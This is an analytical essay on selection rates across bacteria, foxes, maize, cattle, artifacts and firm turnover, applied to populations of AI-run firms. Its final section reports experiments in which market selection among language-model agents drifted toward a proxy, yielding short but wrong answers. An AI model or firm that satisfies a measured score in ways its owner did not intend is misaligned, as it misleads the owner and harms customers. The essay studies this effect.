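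Two further findings are relevant to selection among firms. Lenski and his colleagues had assumed that each useful mutation would drive its competitors extinct, an assumption also built into the takeover formula, but Mauger reports that several branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods. The mutation rate had also risen sharply in three of the nine populations that Lenski and his colleagues measured, and populations with high mutation rates gained fitness faster than the rest. Firms might likewise gain fitness faster if their owners let agents rewrite the firms' instructions more freely.

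When another microbe contaminates a flask, the researchers can intervene by restarting the population from an older sample in the freezer. By August 2024, such incidents had left one population 2,500 generations behind the others, or more than a year of growth. An owner who archives old versions of a firm could also go back to one, though this would not undo what the newer version had done to its customers.

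### Tame foxes

Breeders can produce large changes in far fewer generations than bacteria need, because breeders choose which animals reproduce. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, these parents would score, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean for their generation.

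*Human Social Evolution* reports that most of the original foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but a few were less aggressive and more curious. Several generations later, the foxes typically sought contact with people instead. Some of the founders already showed a mild form of this behavior, so Belyaev did not have to wait for it to arise.

Critics object that the foxes Belyaev started with were not wild. *Human Social Evolution* points out that their ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years. *Being a Dog* describes them as coming from a Canadian farm population that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. If so, the "several generations" leave out most of the selection that produced tame foxes. Belyaev's breeding still changed the animals' behavior, but we shouldn't expect a wild population to change as fast.

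The same problem affects any count that starts with the first AI-run firm. Its owner may have already discarded dozens of other templates before choosing the one it uses, and a population that starts this way could change quickly once selection begins.

The foxes also acquired traits Belyaev had not selected for, including floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts. The usual explanation is that these traits come with tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* disputes this and attributes the traits to disrupted reproduction. Either way, breeders who select for a single trait can change others without meaning to.

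To prevent inbreeding, the researchers periodically brought in foxes from other fur farms. Each fox from a farm that had not selected for tameness probably made the population slightly less tame, but also added variation for later rounds of selection.

### A century of maize

Since 1896, researchers in the Illinois Long Term Selection Experiment have selected separate lines from one population of maize for high or low protein and for high or low oil, with one generation a year. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations. Protein started at 8–12% of the grain and reached 32% in the high line and 4% in the low line. Oil started at 4–6% and reached 20% in the high line and 1% in the low line.

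The gain in protein hardly slowed, unlike the bacteria's progress. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), an early notice about the experiment, reports that the high line rose from 10.9% to 14.83% protein in at most 17 years. That is at least 0.23 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 0.21 over the whole century.

The high lines ended far beyond any plant in the original field. A cross between two good plants can combine favorable genes from both, so selection can go well past the best plant of the first generation. Selection kept working for so long because many genes contribute to the trait. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, researchers who crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines found at least 50 regions of the genome behind the difference in oil, none accounting for more than 2% of it. Later mutations may also have contributed.

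Lenski's bacteria could not combine mutations from separate lineages. Firms that each copy a single parent whole would have the same limit. An owner could instead cross two firms, as breeders cross maize, by merging one firm's sales instructions with the other's purchasing rules. Crossing should allow faster progress, provided that the parts still work together.

The low-oil and low-protein lines both eventually stopped changing. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports almost no oil in the low-oil line, while protein in the low-protein line presumably reached the minimum that a seed needs to survive. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the end of progress in the low-oil line to breeders no longer being able to measure the differences they were selecting for.

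The experiment also suggests that a population can be corrected late. When the researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the lines responded quickly. They still had plenty of variation, even though nobody had brought in new plants. But a reversal takes generations, and someone has to change what gets selected. AI-run firms copied from one template might not retain that much variation.

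Selection can have a visible effect in far fewer than a hundred generations. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* mentions another project in which researchers selected maize for high or low methionine, a nutrient. After four generations the two lines differed by 17.6%. In the paper's own experiment, researchers selected plants for the activity of a gene they had inserted, but the selection acted on a native gene with the same promoter, or switch. A firm owner who selects for a score may similarly end up with firms that achieve it in a way the owner did not intend.

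### Dairy cattle with shorter generations

Unlike the data on foxes and maize, the data on US dairy cattle can be used to test whether selection speeds up when breeders shorten the generation time, because that change happened recently and was recorded in detail.

Bulls give no milk, so dairy breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters' milk, which meant waiting for the daughters to grow up and have calves. In January 2009, US breeders received the first official genomic evaluations, which predict an animal's quality from tens of thousands of markers in its DNA. Breeders could then choose a bull before any of his daughters produced milk. The equivalent for firms would be predicting how well a firm will perform instead of waiting a long time to find out.

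*The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* gives the average age of parents in US Holsteins, the most common dairy breed, before the change and about five years after it.

| Parents | Before (years) | After (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 7 | 3 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4 | 3 |
| Fathers of cows | 7 | 5 |
| Mothers of cows | 4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.65 |

Generation intervals in dairy cattle have continued to fall. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* reports that fathers only a year and a half old are becoming common. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, expects little further reduction without advanced laboratory methods, because the animals already reproduce at close to the youngest possible age.

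Breeders summarize a bull's genetic value in an index called net merit, which estimates the lifetime profit from his daughters. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the national evaluations, reports in *The Effect of Genomics* that average net merit rose by $40.33 a year from 2005 to 2010 and by $79.20 a year from 2016 to 2020. Cole reports that the yearly gain in protein yield almost doubled and the yearly gain in fat yield increased by about 50%.

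Shorter generations can explain most of this increase. The average age of a bull's parents fell from 5.5 years to 3, which would raise the yearly gain by 83% if each generation still gained as much as before. The actual increase was 96%. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) also attributes the doubling mainly to shorter generations. But it reports that the yearly gain had already tripled before genomic selection, from $13 in 2000–2004 to $40 in 2005–2009, so some of the later increase might have happened without it.

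French data show that the gain can also fall well short of the cut in generation time. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared three breeds before and after the change.

| Breed | Generation time divided by | Increase in yearly gain | Change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50% | −12% |
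| Normande | 1.9 | 71% | −10% |
| Holstein | 2.0 | 33% | −34% |

The last column is derived from the other two. Every breed gained more per year but less per generation. Selection accuracy, selection intensity or genetic variation must therefore have fallen, according to the breeder's equation.

The predictions also become less accurate over time. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that the link between a DNA marker and the gene it stands for weakens as chromosomes recombine over the generations, so breeders have to keep recording how much milk the cows give and recalculating each marker's weight in the prediction. An owner who selected AI-run firms with a predictive model could probably shorten each round of selection a great deal, but would still have to let enough firms run long enough to check the model.

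Cole estimates that even in US Holsteins, which are intensively bred, better management accounted for 40% of the increase in protein production over 55 years, and genetics for the other 60%. Since 2009 the share of genetics has averaged 67%.

### Units for the pace of change

Protein percentages, dollars and growth rates have no common scale. Biologists who compare different traits use two units. A *darwin* measures proportional change per million years. If the average of a trait goes from *x*₁ to *x*₂ over a time Δ*t*, in millions of years, its rate in darwins is

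$$\frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\Delta t}$$

A *haldane* measures change in standard deviations per generation. With *σ* as the standard deviation of ln *x* in the population and *g* as the number of generations, the rate in haldanes is

$$\frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\sigma\, g}$$

If the average order size in a population of firms grows by 10% in a year, the rate of change is about 95,000 darwins, however many generations of firms the year contains. If *σ* is 0.2 and the year contains four generations, the rate is 0.12 haldanes. With 52 generations, it falls to 0.009 haldanes because the same growth is spread over more generations. The haldane is the better unit for measuring how much selection achieves per generation, but it requires records of variation and generation time.

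Both units give high rates over short periods. The average beak size in a finch population may rise after a drought and fall after a wet year. A biologist who measures one of these swings finds fast evolution, but comparing the first year with the fiftieth may show almost none. The average rate also falls when a trait changes quickly and then settles, because the same change is divided by a longer time. Random drift lowers the average rate too. After a hundred steps in random directions, a trait is typically only about ten steps from where it started, so its average rate is a tenth of the rate for a single step.

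According to *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, measured rates stay stable when change continues in one direction. The rate in the maize experiment was fairly close to stable. In darwins, which measure proportional change, the rate for high protein was about 18,000 over the first 17 years and 11,000 over the whole century. Rates normally fall much more steeply when the time span grows that much.

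### Tools and pots

Human culture is a useful case of guided variation because people redesign things on purpose but no breeder directs culture as a whole. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artifacts with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The artifacts included arrowheads, pottery, clay pipes and longhouses, and archaeologists had measured a dimension of each, such as length or thickness. He measured the rates in darwins because archaeologists often do not report standard deviations and artifacts such as pots have no clear generation length.

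The simple averages were 4,709 darwins for artifacts and 3,187 for animals. However, measured rates were lower over longer time spans in both groups, so Perreault fitted a line to each group's log rate against log time span and compared the lines at equal spans.

| Time span | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
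| 100 years | 4% | 15% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

The figures for 100 years follow from the slopes of his lines. In these data, culture changes no faster than biology over a month. The difference grows over longer periods because artifacts keep more of their change than animals' bodies, which tend to stay close to how they were.

The table also shows why extrapolation is risky. If artifacts grew by 2.2% every year for a thousand years, they would end up billions of times their original size. Estimating a year of change in AI-run firms by multiplying one hectic month's change by 12 could be the same kind of mistake, unless something kept pushing the firms in one direction.

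Perreault also calculated the rates per generation, assuming 20-year human generations and leaving out fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. Culture changed faster over every time span, even spans shorter than a human generation. People can copy and improve a tool without waiting for their children to inherit it.

Perreault's numbers probably understate the fastest cultural changes. When one style of pottery suddenly replaces another, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the local potters changed their habits or new people moved in. He therefore used only places where the population seemed continuous, which may have excluded some rapid changes. He also cautions that arrowhead size may not be representative of institutions or social norms, which are closer to the traits of a firm.

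### Songs, novels and cars

In 2020 the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues reached a different picture with modern culture. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their data:

- 17,094 songs from the US Hot 100 chart, 1960–2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the US, 1950–2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840–1890
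- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960–2008

The researchers tracked scores of traits, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the theme of grief in novels. They compared how fast these traits changed with the rates found in long-term studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Culture changed at about the same pace as the animals.

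Leroi's team handled the problem of time spans differently from Perreault. They followed each trait over time, rather than drawing one line through hundreds of unrelated measurements, and compared it with the traits of animals that biologists had also followed for decades. Their models could then distinguish traits that moved steadily in one direction from traits that swung around a preferred value. Leroi's example of the swings is guitar rock, which goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again some years later, and returns to the charts until listeners tire of it.

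The choice of animals explains part of the disagreement. Biologists had picked the species that Leroi's team used hoping to see evolution happen, and the team treats them as close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault compared artifacts with animals in general. Over 50 years, his lines imply a typical change of 11% for artifacts and 3% for animals, so an animal that changes three times as fast as usual would match the artifacts. The two results are compatible because culture may change faster than the average animal and about as fast as the fastest well-studied ones. Leroi's team also accepts that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms.

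Leroi summarizes the finding for pop music as "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same." The turnover of hits has accelerated. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching first place each year rose from roughly a dozen to about 40 over three decades. Replacing items faster does not necessarily change their traits faster, particularly when producers and customers both prefer what they know. Customers' preferences could likewise keep AI-run firms similar over time, even if each firm lasted only days.

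New ideas from outside can break such stability for a while. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures how much the popularity of opening moves in the board game Go shifts each year, in standard deviations. The pace rose steadily after the internet arrived, peaked briefly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated a human champion, and has slowed in more recent years. Players seem to have taken up the program's ideas quickly and then run out of new ones to adopt, although these data alone do not establish the cause.

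### The cases side by side

The bacteria have gone through hundreds of times as many generations as the maize, but their measured gain is much smaller. The comparison is rough because fitness and protein content are different traits, but two differences between the experiments explain much of the contrast. The bacteria started almost identical, so useful variants had to arise by mutation, whereas the maize contained many from the first year. The maize breeders also measured one trait and chose the parents themselves, while the bacteria competed for glucose.

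A population of AI-run firms could change like the maize or like the bacteria. If the firms were replaced every week, the population would go through a hundred generations in less than two years. To respond as the maize did, it would also need varied templates, faithful copying and an owner who selected strictly for one measurable result. Firms copied from a single template and left to compete would be closer to the bacteria, unless their agents designed useful variants themselves.

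| System | Generation time | Generations observed | Change achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 3.6 hours per doubling | 82,500 doublings, or about 57,000 effective generations | Fitness up 26% after 2,000 doublings and 72% after 60,000; citrate use in one of 12 populations after 31,000 |
| Silver foxes | At least a year | Several until the typical reaction reversed, after perhaps 50 of earlier selection | From fear and aggression to seeking contact with people |
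| Illinois maize | 1 year | 100 | Protein from 8–12% to 32% or 4%; oil from 4–6% to 20% or 1% |
| US Holsteins before genomic selection | 5.5 years | About 2 per decade | Net merit up $40 a year |
| US Holsteins with genomic selection | 3.65 years, later less | About 3 per decade | Net merit up $79 a year |
| Artifacts | 20 years, by assumption | 50 in 1,000 years | Typical dimension changes by 42% |
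| Songs, cars, novels and medical articles | No agreed value | 48 to 60 years of data | About the same pace as fast-changing wild animals |

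## How often human firms are founded, copied and closed

About one in seven workplaces in the United States is new each year. At that pace, workplaces go through roughly 1.4 effective generations per decade, about half as many as US dairy cattle. Most new businesses have no identifiable parent, so there are even fewer generations in which one firm copies another.

### Firms, establishments and jobs

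An establishment is usually a single location, such as a shop, a factory or an office. A firm is a business that exists as a legal entity, and it may own many establishments. When a supermarket chain opens a branch, it adds one establishment but no new firm.

US employers opened 323,000 new private-sector establishments in the first quarter of 2026, or 3.4% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). The quarterly rates of new openings for the year to March 2026 add up to 13.8%. The most recent figure for permanent closures is 310,000, or 3.3%, for the second quarter of 2025.

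Turnover is much lower when measured in jobs. Over the same four quarters, new establishments accounted for about 2.9% of private-sector employment. They started with about three employees each, while the average establishment has about 14. Establishments that close also have about three employees each.

We should count each firm once if we want to know what share of firms mislead their customers. But to find out how many customers deal with such a firm, we have to consider size, because one large retailer may have more customers than a thousand new kiosks.

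Human firms also grow by expanding existing establishments. In the first quarter of 2026, expanding establishments added 5.9 million jobs, about six times as many as new establishments did. A count of generations leaves out this growth, although it is one of the main ways a successful firm gains influence.

The main US source on firms is the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual series that runs to 2023 (*2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available*, 2025). Using an earlier release, Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, report that 8.9% of firms were new in 2021, the highest share since the Great Recession. This rate is lower than the one for establishments, partly because new branches of old firms don't count as new firms. An annual series misses firms that open and close between two yearly counts.

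Yanatma (2025) reports that people founded 3.5 million enterprises in the European Union in 2023 and 2.8 million closed, out of more than 33 million. The official founding and closure rates were 10.5% and 8.5%. Most new enterprises are tiny. The 3.4 million founded in 2022 created 3.7 million jobs, about 1.1 each, according to Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* (2025).

The Croatian Bureau of Statistics reports that 89% of firms founded in 2020 survived for one year, 77% for two, 67% for three and 60% for four. So between 10% and 14% of the remaining firms closed each year. Firms founded in 2019 had a worse first year, probably because of the pandemic, and 49% of them lasted five years.

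### How long public companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies* (2015). They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's recorded birth can therefore come long after its founding.

The researchers measured the half-life of companies, which is the time it takes for half of a group to disappear. Their lowest estimate, 7 years, uses only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period, so it leaves out the longest-lived ones. Methods that include the survivors gave 10.5 to 11.9 years. They consider about 10 years typical.

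A company's age hardly affected its chance of disappearing in a given year, except in its first few years on the market. Companies were somewhat safer then, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors.

This result bears on how strongly selection acts. If some companies had a lasting advantage in survival, the weak ones would disappear first and the average risk among the rest would fall with age. A nearly constant risk suggests that lasting differences were small, or that something else, such as outdated habits, made older companies more vulnerable and hid the decline. Some differences did exist, since companies that were larger at the start tended to last longer.

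Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8%, so most of the deaths were not failures either. An acquired company may continue as a division with the same staff and methods, and it may have attracted a buyer because it was successful.

Eurostat, by contrast, does not count firms that open or close solely because of a merger, break-up or restructuring, so its death rate is not directly comparable with that of Daepp and colleagues.

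### Effective generations per decade

Adding up the quarterly birth rates of US establishments gives the approximate number of effective generations since the start of the count. The 40 rates from April 2016 to March 2026 add up to 136.4%, or 1.36 effective generations. Weighted by jobs, the total for the same decade is only 0.29 effective generations.

For public companies, a half-life of 10 years corresponds to an exit rate of ln 2 / 10, or 6.9% a year. If a new company replaces each one that leaves, there are 0.69 effective generations per decade, with half of the original companies remaining after 10 years.

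| Population and measure | Share replaced per year | Effective generations per decade |
|---|---|---|
| US establishments, by number, 2016–2026 | 13.6% | 1.36 |
| US establishments, by jobs, 2016–2026 | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| EU enterprises, 2023 | 10.5% | 1.05 |
| US firms, 2021 | 8.9% | 0.89 |
| North American public companies, 1950–2009 | 5.8–9.9% | 0.6–1.0 |

The third and fourth rows assume that the one-year rate holds for ten years. The last row covers half-lives from 12 years down to 7.

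At these rates, ten effective generations would take 73 years for US establishments and 112 years for US firms. Yudkowsky's rough figure of at most ten generations of corporations is therefore plausible for about a century of business.

### How old firms are when they have offspring

Generation time, unlike effective generations, can be estimated only for firms with known parents. The best-documented parents are firms whose employees left to start their own businesses, called spinoffs.

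*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reviews studies of spinoffs that stayed in their parent's industry. Among makers of cars, lasers and semiconductors, and among law firms, the rate at which a firm produced spinoffs rose until about age 14 and then fell. An earlier review, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), reports that the rate rose through age 10 among biotechnology firms in San Diego, though the biotechnology study included no older parents. It also reports that age made little difference among disk drive makers, except that firms that had entered the industry by 1976 produced fewer spinoffs.

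The peak at 14 is not yet the generation time, because most firms close before they reach that age. The average age of parents is

$$\frac{\int a\,\ell(a)\,m(a)\,da}{\int \ell(a)\,m(a)\,da}$$

where *a* is age, *ℓ*(*a*) is the share of firms still open at that age, and *m*(*a*) is the rate at which an open firm produces spinoffs. Suppose 10% of the remaining firms close each year, and the spinoff rate rises steadily from zero to its peak at age 14, then falls back to zero by age 28. The average parent is then 11 years old. If the rate stays at its peak after age 14, the average is 15 years. A generation time of 11 to 15 years means 0.7 to 0.9 generations per decade, close to the figures for firms in the table.

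*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) traced the previous employers of people who founded or led 5,112 venture-backed start-ups between 1986 and 1999. Other things being equal, a public company twice as old as another produced only about 4% fewer start-ups. The researchers advise caution because they could measure age only imprecisely. Still, a slight decline is consistent with a peak at around age 14 if most public companies are older than that.

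The timing of spinoffs depends on events at the parent firm as well as its age. Spinoffs are more common around the time another company buys the parent, particularly a buyer from outside the industry, and after an outsider takes over as chief executive. They can also come very early in the parent's life. Two executives who had helped found the carmaker E.R. Thomas-Detroit in 1906 went on to help found Hudson in 1909.

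Chains and franchises can be faster because they open new outlets from an existing plan. If each outlet serves as the model for one new outlet a year, the number of outlets doubles annually, and a chain would grow from one outlet to 100 in less than seven years. By the integral, that growth amounts to ln 100, or 4.6, effective generations, more than three times as many as US establishments went through in the last decade.

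A real chain could grow at this pace with fewer generations of copying. If headquarters copies the original outlet every time, the hundredth outlet is one generation removed from the first, and the outlet being copied is older at each opening. The official statistics count new outlets but don't record which outlet each was copied from, so they don't show whether a chain copied its original outlet or its newer ones.

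### How much more often weaker firms close

To estimate how strongly selection acts on firms, we need to know how much a difference between them affects their survival or copying. Productivity would be the natural difference to use, but comparing closure rates across kinds of start-up can serve as a rough substitute. *Survival of spinoffs and other startups* (Fackler and Schnabel, 2013) compares spinoffs with start-ups that had no parent firm, using records covering half of all German workplaces with employees subject to social security. A new workplace counted as a spinoff only if more than 80% of its first employees came from a single existing workplace.

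| Type of start-up | Survived five years, West Germany | Survived five years, East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Spinoff whose parent continued | 74% | 67% |
| Spinoff whose parent closed | 69% | 59% |
| No parent firm | 56% | 47% |

Spinoffs tended to be larger and have more skilled staff, but they were less likely to close even after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

In West Germany, spinoffs with a continuing parent were 1.32 times (74/56) as likely to survive five years as start-ups without a parent. At the EU's birth rate of 10.5% a year, one effective generation takes about 9.5 years. If the gap in closure rates lasted that long, the ratio would grow to 1.32<sup>1.9</sup>, or about 1.7, which is a selection strength of 70% per generation. For spinoffs whose parent had closed, the same calculation gives about 50%. The survival curves of spinoffs and other start-ups did not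 converge much over time, so assuming a lasting gap is reasonable.

These numbers are large compared with the 3% advantage of the gene in Yudkowsky's example, but they combine the effects of every difference between spinoffs and other start-ups, including experienced staff and existing customer contacts. Any single trait, such as a pricing method, would probably have a much smaller effect. The estimate also covers only survival and assumes that both groups produce spinoffs of their own at the same rate. Klepper and Thompson found that better-performing firms produce more spinoffs, which would add to the spinoffs' advantage.

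Even with faithful copying, a trait with a 50% advantage would take about 51 years at the EU rate to spread from a tenth of all firms to half of them. If it started in a single firm among 10,000, it would take more than two centuries to reach half.

### What business records leave out

Most new firms have no parent that researchers can identify. *Employee Spinoffs and Other Entrants* reports that employee spinoffs made up between one-sixth and one-third of new private-sector firms in Brazil between 1995 and 2001. The share is lower when researchers look for a manager who came from a firm in the same industry, and higher when they look for a quarter of the staff coming from one firm. Klepper and Thompson report a share of 20% or more in many innovative industries. If these shares held for all US firms, only about 0.15 to 0.3 of the 0.89 effective generations per decade would have a known parent.

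Founders without such a parent may still have borrowed ideas from existing firms, and a founder who leaves an employer may do so to work differently. The shares are therefore useful for estimating how many lineages researchers can trace, but not how much firms inherit.

Closures are just as hard to interpret. US statistics record the same event when a baker retires and nobody takes over the shop as when a bakery goes bankrupt, because in both cases employment falls to zero and stays there. When a business is sold, the new owner may register the same workplace under a new number, which could look like one closure and one founding. To correct for this, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to link such records, and Fackler and Schnabel looked for groups of workers who had moved together from one number to another.

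US statistics on establishment births and deaths could miss AI-run firms. They cover only businesses with employees, so they leave out 2.4 million registered businesses that have none and would leave out any AI-run firm without human staff. They would also miss a firm with staff that opened in January and closed in February, because they use employment in the third month of each quarter.

The Bureau also publishes closures late, because it waits several quarters to see whether a closed establishment reopens. Closures for the second quarter of 2025 were not published until October 28, 2026. A population of AI-run firms that was replaced every week would have gone through nearly 70 effective generations between the end of that quarter and the publication date.

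### Founding since AI tools spread

AI tools could make it easier to start a business, but the US figures don't show faster founding since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Year | New US establishments | Average employees at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 953,000 | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 1,038,000 | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 1,398,000 | 2.8 |
| 2022 | 1,407,000 | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 1,307,000 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 1,291,000 | 3.0 |
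| 2025 | 1,305,000 | 3.0 |

These totals are sums of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly figures. The large increase came during the pandemic, before most people had access to capable AI tools. Founding has since settled below its peak but well above its 2019 level, and the first quarter of 2026 was slightly weaker than the same quarter of 2025. The average size of new establishments has hardly changed since 2022, though it might have fallen if AI were replacing their first few employees. AI could still have prevented a steeper decline in founding, or increased the number of one-person businesses, which these figures don't cover.

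Recent European figures don't suggest an acceleration either. Eunews' *Businesses insolvencies outpace registrations in the second quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that new registrations fell 0.5% from the previous quarter, while closures due to insolvency rose 5.7%.

Applications to start a business suggest a larger increase in new firms than actually occurred. Fikri and Newman (2024) report that Americans filed a record 5.5 million applications in 2023. Nearly 1.8 million of these were highly likely to lead to a business with employees, 484,000 more than in 2019. But the number of new establishments rose by only 269,000 over the same period, and some of those were branches of existing firms. Delays between applying and opening are unlikely to explain the difference, since the number of new establishments did not rise further in 2024 or 2025.

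The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Monthly Data Release* (2026) reports business applications and actual formations separately. Estimates of generations should count only formations, because an application that never becomes an operating business has no results for selection to act on.

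## Experiments on selection among language-model agents

In a simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, a population of AI agents went from mostly wrong answers to mostly right ones in slightly less than one effective generation. US workplaces take about seven years to go through one. Such experiments suggest that a few generations of selection can greatly change agents' behavior if the underlying model is already capable of the new behavior. Behavior can also spread among agents when none of them is replaced.

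### Two markets and a control

The experimenters ran ten populations of 20 agents in each of two markets and a control. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and started with its own rewording of a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, all agents in a population got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). In both markets, agents earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged them one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The control had no payments or fines, and agents left at random.

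Nobody told the agents how the market paid or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The language model that rewrote the instructions for new agents didn't know the payment rules either. Any adaptation to the market therefore had to come from selection.

| | Wrong answers fined | Length charged | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
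| Effective generations in 25 rounds | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding families left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest family's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for length, although that market put no price on accuracy. The model usually gets such problems right only when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Across all agents in the experiment, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82. Similarly, an owner who keeps closing the most expensive AI-run firms could unintentionally end up with careless ones.

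### Why so few generations were enough

Selection was very strong. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. An agent with the initial accuracy of 37% lost an average of 215 units per round, so its starting balance of 1,000 lasted about five rounds. In the market that charged for length, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the average agent initially used three times as many.

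These rules also explain why the two markets differed so much in turnover. In one market, once most agents answered correctly, they earned money and stopped going bankrupt. Agents in the other market were still losing an average of 60 units per round at the end, so bankruptcies continued. A population can therefore have few generations because it has already adapted, rather than because selection has been weak.

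In the market that charged for length, the most successful founder's family grew from 5% of the population to 93% in 2.5 effective generations. The takeover formula gives a rough estimate of its advantage, about 800% per generation. Some of this was luck, since the largest family also grew to 32% when agents left at random, which would look like an advantage of 140%.

The small population also made the trait spread faster. A trait with an 800% advantage needs 2.7 generations to spread from one agent to nearly all of a population of 20, but 8.4 generations in a population of 10,000.

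Each rewrite could also have a large effect, because a single sentence in an agent's instructions can change how it works on every problem. A typical mutation in a bacterium changes a tiny part of its DNA, whereas the language model could completely restructure an agent's instructions or add new rules. By the final rounds, instructions in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the other market included "You are a silent calculator".

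Finally, the model could already do the arithmetic. The instructions only had to make it write out the steps, or stop it from doing so. Selection spread an existing ability, as it did with the tame foxes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many generations a population would need to evolve an elaborate new strategy.

Selection might have been even faster with better testing. The experimenters ranked possible parents by profit per round played, so in the market with fines, a newcomer that had answered one question correctly ranked as high as an agent that had answered 20 correctly. Some of the copied instructions must have come from agents that were merely lucky.

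### Bias in the rewriting step

Accuracy also rose when agents left at random, from 38% to 67%. Pilgrim and colleagues do not count this rise as reliable, because after they corrected for running 12 significance tests, the probability of so large a change arising by chance was 11.7%, above the usual threshold of 5%. But they can't rule out that the rewriting step was biased. A language model asked to vary instructions may tend to make them more elaborate, and more elaborate instructions may lead to longer and more accurate answers.

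Such a bias belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation. If the rise was real, it amounts to about 12 percentage points per effective generation. Rewriting would then account for about 11 of the 57 points that accuracy gained over 0.9 generations in the market with fines, and selection would account for most of the gain. In the other market, accuracy fell, so selection would have had to outweigh the upward bias from rewriting.

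The experimenters also compared the final rounds directly. Both markets differed significantly from the control in accuracy, and the market that charged for length also differed significantly in tokens used. Answers in the market with fines were longer than in the control, but not significantly, so rewriting alone might explain the difference.

A bias like this matters for AI-run firms because their owners will probably use language models to adapt templates. If the model tends to make instructions more cautious or more aggressive, each new firm moves a little in that direction, regardless of which firms succeed. Owners could measure the bias by running the same kind of control, copying firms at random.

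### Cooperation over several generations

An early study of selection among language-model agents, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), lacked such a control. In the study, 12 agents play a game in which each starts with 10 units of a resource. Every round, the agents meet in new pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. All the agents get richer if they all give, but each can gain by keeping its own units and accepting gifts. Donors see how the recipient treated its previous partner, so they can refuse to give to agents that gave little.

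After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents replaced the others, and each wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, replacing half the population nine times, which amounts to 4.5 effective generations. A run with the most expensive model cost $10.21, or about a dollar for each of the ten generations.

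Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose little if at all with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Small differences in the first generation may therefore determine whether cooperation develops, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

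It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the populations might have moved in these directions even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic markets, these agents knew the rules and that the better-performing half would survive, so they could design strategies to survive, which makes the study a case of guided variation.

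The strategies became more complicated over time, but not all the additions were useful. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation called for larger donations in the last 14% of rounds, but agents never learned how many rounds remained, so they could not apply this rule. A firm's instructions could accumulate useless rules in the same way, which would make them harder for a human reviewer to read.

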